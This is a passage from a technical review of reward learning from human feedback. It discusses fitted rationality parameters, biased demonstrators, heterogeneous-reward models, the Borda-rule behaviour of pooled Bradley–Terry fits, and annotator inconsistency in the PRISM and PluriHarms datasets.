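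Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. A low guess is safer in their simulations, but it loses information about the size of the gaps in reward between options. They also state that the true reward maximises the likelihood at any β if the person never errs. That isn't true in general, because a reward with larger gaps can make the same choices more probable.

They then simulated three biases. Myopic people discounted the future too heavily, "extremal" people focused on the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For demonstrations, fitting β instead of setting it to 1 reduced the loss from the myopic and extremal biases but made no difference for optimism. A learner given the exact bias often did much better than one using either a fitted β or β = 1.

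A fitted β helps with biased people because it makes the learner give less weight to misleading choices, but those choices still count as evidence for the wrong option. Suppose a myopic person with β = 1 faces two kinds of choice equally often. One offers a reward of 1 or 2 now, and the other offers 1 now or 3 in ten steps. At the correct discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth 1.8, but the person discounts at 0.8 and values it at only 0.3. A learner that knows the rewards but not the bias fits β = 0.25.

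| Choice | Actual | Fitted at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 now over 1 now | 73% | 56% |
| 3 later over 1 now | 34% | 55% |

The fitted β is a compromise between the two choices. With it, the model understates how reliably the person chooses between immediate rewards and still mispredicts their choice about waiting. Explaining both choices would require a model that includes the discounting.

Ghosal and colleagues also calculated the fit with unlimited data, and found that it can fail in two ways. When the demonstrator is extremely optimistic, no combination of reward and β comes close to describing the behaviour. When the demonstrator is extremely myopic, the Boltzmann model describes the behaviour almost perfectly, but it does so equally well with nearly any reward, so the fit can't identify the true one. A close fit is therefore not enough to show that the learned reward is right.

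The user study had seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. This improved inference from demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose the kind of feedback, because it could request comparisons instead of poor demonstrations. But all participants were assigned the same rewards, so the study tests the effects of clumsiness and bias but not of disagreement. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann choice with a fitted β.

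### Models that let rewards differ

A slightly weaker assumption is that people's rewards vary randomly around a common one, as in the model of Noothigattu and colleagues. They justify this with John Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar, in which people share a set of moral rules but apply them imperfectly.

Their guarantee, that matching the teachers' feature counts earns roughly the average return, requires a large number of teachers:

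n ≥ 72 × ln(2/δ) × d / (ε² (1 − γ)²)

Here d is the number of features, ε the allowed error in return and δ the probability of failure. With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 266,000 teachers. Returns in that setting can be as large as 32. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that one earlier project collected ethical judgements from 1.3 million people.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that, in a simpler problem with a single state, a learner can sometimes do better than the average teacher. Each of 500 simulated teachers picked the best of three options according to their own weights. In some settings, the option that was best under the shared reward was the least popular. Choosing the most popular option failed in those settings, but fitting the shared reward to the options' popularity found the best one in nearly every run unless almost nobody chose it. The method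 works because it is given the form of the disagreement, a normal distribution with the same spread for every feature. A population with two opposed camps would violate this assumption, and a reward halfway between them might suit nobody. They add that if the group's values don't centre on a reasonable moral system, learning from them may produce undesirable behaviour.

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split each demonstrator's reward into a common task and a personal strategy:

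R_i = R₀ + α_i S_i

R₀ is the task reward, S_i is the reward for strategy i, and α_i is its weight. A penalty on S_i pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R₀. The individual part has the same form as IRLEED's bias term, but Chen and colleagues treat it as a legitimate preference. For example, two tennis players may both want to win, while one likes to attack at the net and the other plays from the back of the court.

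The next table compares the method with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which fits one reward to all the strategies. It shows the correlation between the learned and true task rewards.

| Task | Strategies | Shared and individual rewards | One reward (AIRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| One-legged robot | 2 | 0.943 | 0.89 |

In a separate experiment, ten people guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls. The learned task reward could not be compared with a true reward, but it was higher for successful returns than for recordings the researchers had altered to look like misses.

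The method needs a label for the strategy in each recording and assumes that everyone performs the task nearly optimally. It has no noise parameter, so it may fit a clumsy player's errors as a style. It also can't separate a shared goal from a shared habit. If most of the pendulum strategies had leaned left, R₀ would probably have included some of that lean.

A learner can also give up the shared reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that divide annotators into groups and fit a reward to each group. Other methods give each person a different mixture of a few common rewards, which takes much less data than fitting a separate reward to each person. A chatbot could then offer several answers, write a compromise, or use the reward that suits the current user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what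 people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

Fitting a separate reward to each person still can't separate noise from preference, because the fit estimates only the product β_i r_i. This matters when a system adds the fitted rewards across people. If two people have equally strong but opposite tastes, and their β values are 2 and 0.5, the sum weights the first person's preference four times as heavily.

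### Reward fitting as voting

When people disagree, fitting one reward to all of them amounts to making a collective decision. Halpern and colleagues use social choice theory, which studies such decisions, to identify the voting rule implicit in a pooled Bradley–Terry fit. With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every answer, the fit ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. This happens because each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate at the optimum, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

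Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The pooled fit therefore ranks B first, as the Borda rule would, although most people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, which critics say can reward blandness.

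Halpern and colleagues' result doesn't cover fits with a separate β for each person, but the outcome in this example is easy to calculate. If β_i ≥ 0, the reward that ranks the answers A, B, C explains the 60 people perfectly with a very large β, and the other 40 get a β of 0. The joint fit therefore ranks A first. Estimating reliability has replaced a compromise with the majority's favourite, although nobody in the example made an error.

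### Answers without a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues question the more basic assumption that an annotator's answer expresses a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

In PRISM, when the same person rated nearly identical material more than once, 136 of the 683 pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting on three occasions and rated the replies 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 17% of the paired ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it.

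Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which the same annotator gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 involved no real attitude, as with the greeting. Another 14 involved opinions formed on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive. In four, the annotator seemed to have misread the task, and only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, not PRISM as a whole.

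They argue that a separate noise parameter for each annotator would not solve the problem, because it would treat all these cases alike. Someone who rates greetings at random may have firm views about politics, and a single low β would discount both. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

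### Data that could separate noise from disagreement

A shared reward is easiest to justify when a task has a checkable result, such as judging which of two people is older or fitting a nut onto a rod. People who get these wrong would usually accept correction. Halpern and colleagues also acknowledge that single-reward methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Questions of style, politics and morality are the hardest to fit with a shared reward, because people may stand by their answers after seeing everyone else's. Many chatbot comparisons involve both kinds of question, for instance when one response is more accurate and the other more tactful.

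The most direct test is to ask the same person the same question twice. In the first example of this section, everyone picks the kind of answer they like 88% of the time, so people in both groups repeat their choice 79% of the time, while a guesser does so only 50% of the time. About a dozen repeated questions would begin to distinguish a person with minority tastes from a guesser, without assuming which answer is better.

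Halpern and colleagues describe a related result for whole populations. With one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposite preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish the two populations under fairly mild conditions. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

Repetition alone can't distinguish a preference from a habit, since someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer will repeat their choice if the layout stays the same. Changing the order or wording can expose such a habit. Assigning people a goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did in their experiments, removes differences in taste and leaves only errors.

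| Test | Random noise | Different taste | Habit or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | Answers often change | Answers mostly stay the same | Answers mostly stay the same |
| New order or wording | Answers often change | Answers mostly stay the same | Answers may change in a predictable way |
| Assigned goal | Scattered errors | Few errors | The same errors again |

Some disagreements would pass every test in the table. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews about how people understood the criteria, or statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups.

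Asking people the same questions again could also show whether the PRISM coefficient of 0.283 for people aged 55 to 64 means that they choose more precisely or only that their tastes are closer to the fitted reward. If they choose more precisely, they should repeat their own choices more often, 66% of the time compared with 61% for the baseline group at a reward gap of 1. If only their tastes are closer, the two groups may repeat their choices equally often. Each group would have to answer about 650 repeated comparisons for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. PRISM has only 683 pairs of near-duplicate ratings across all ages, so this test would require new data.
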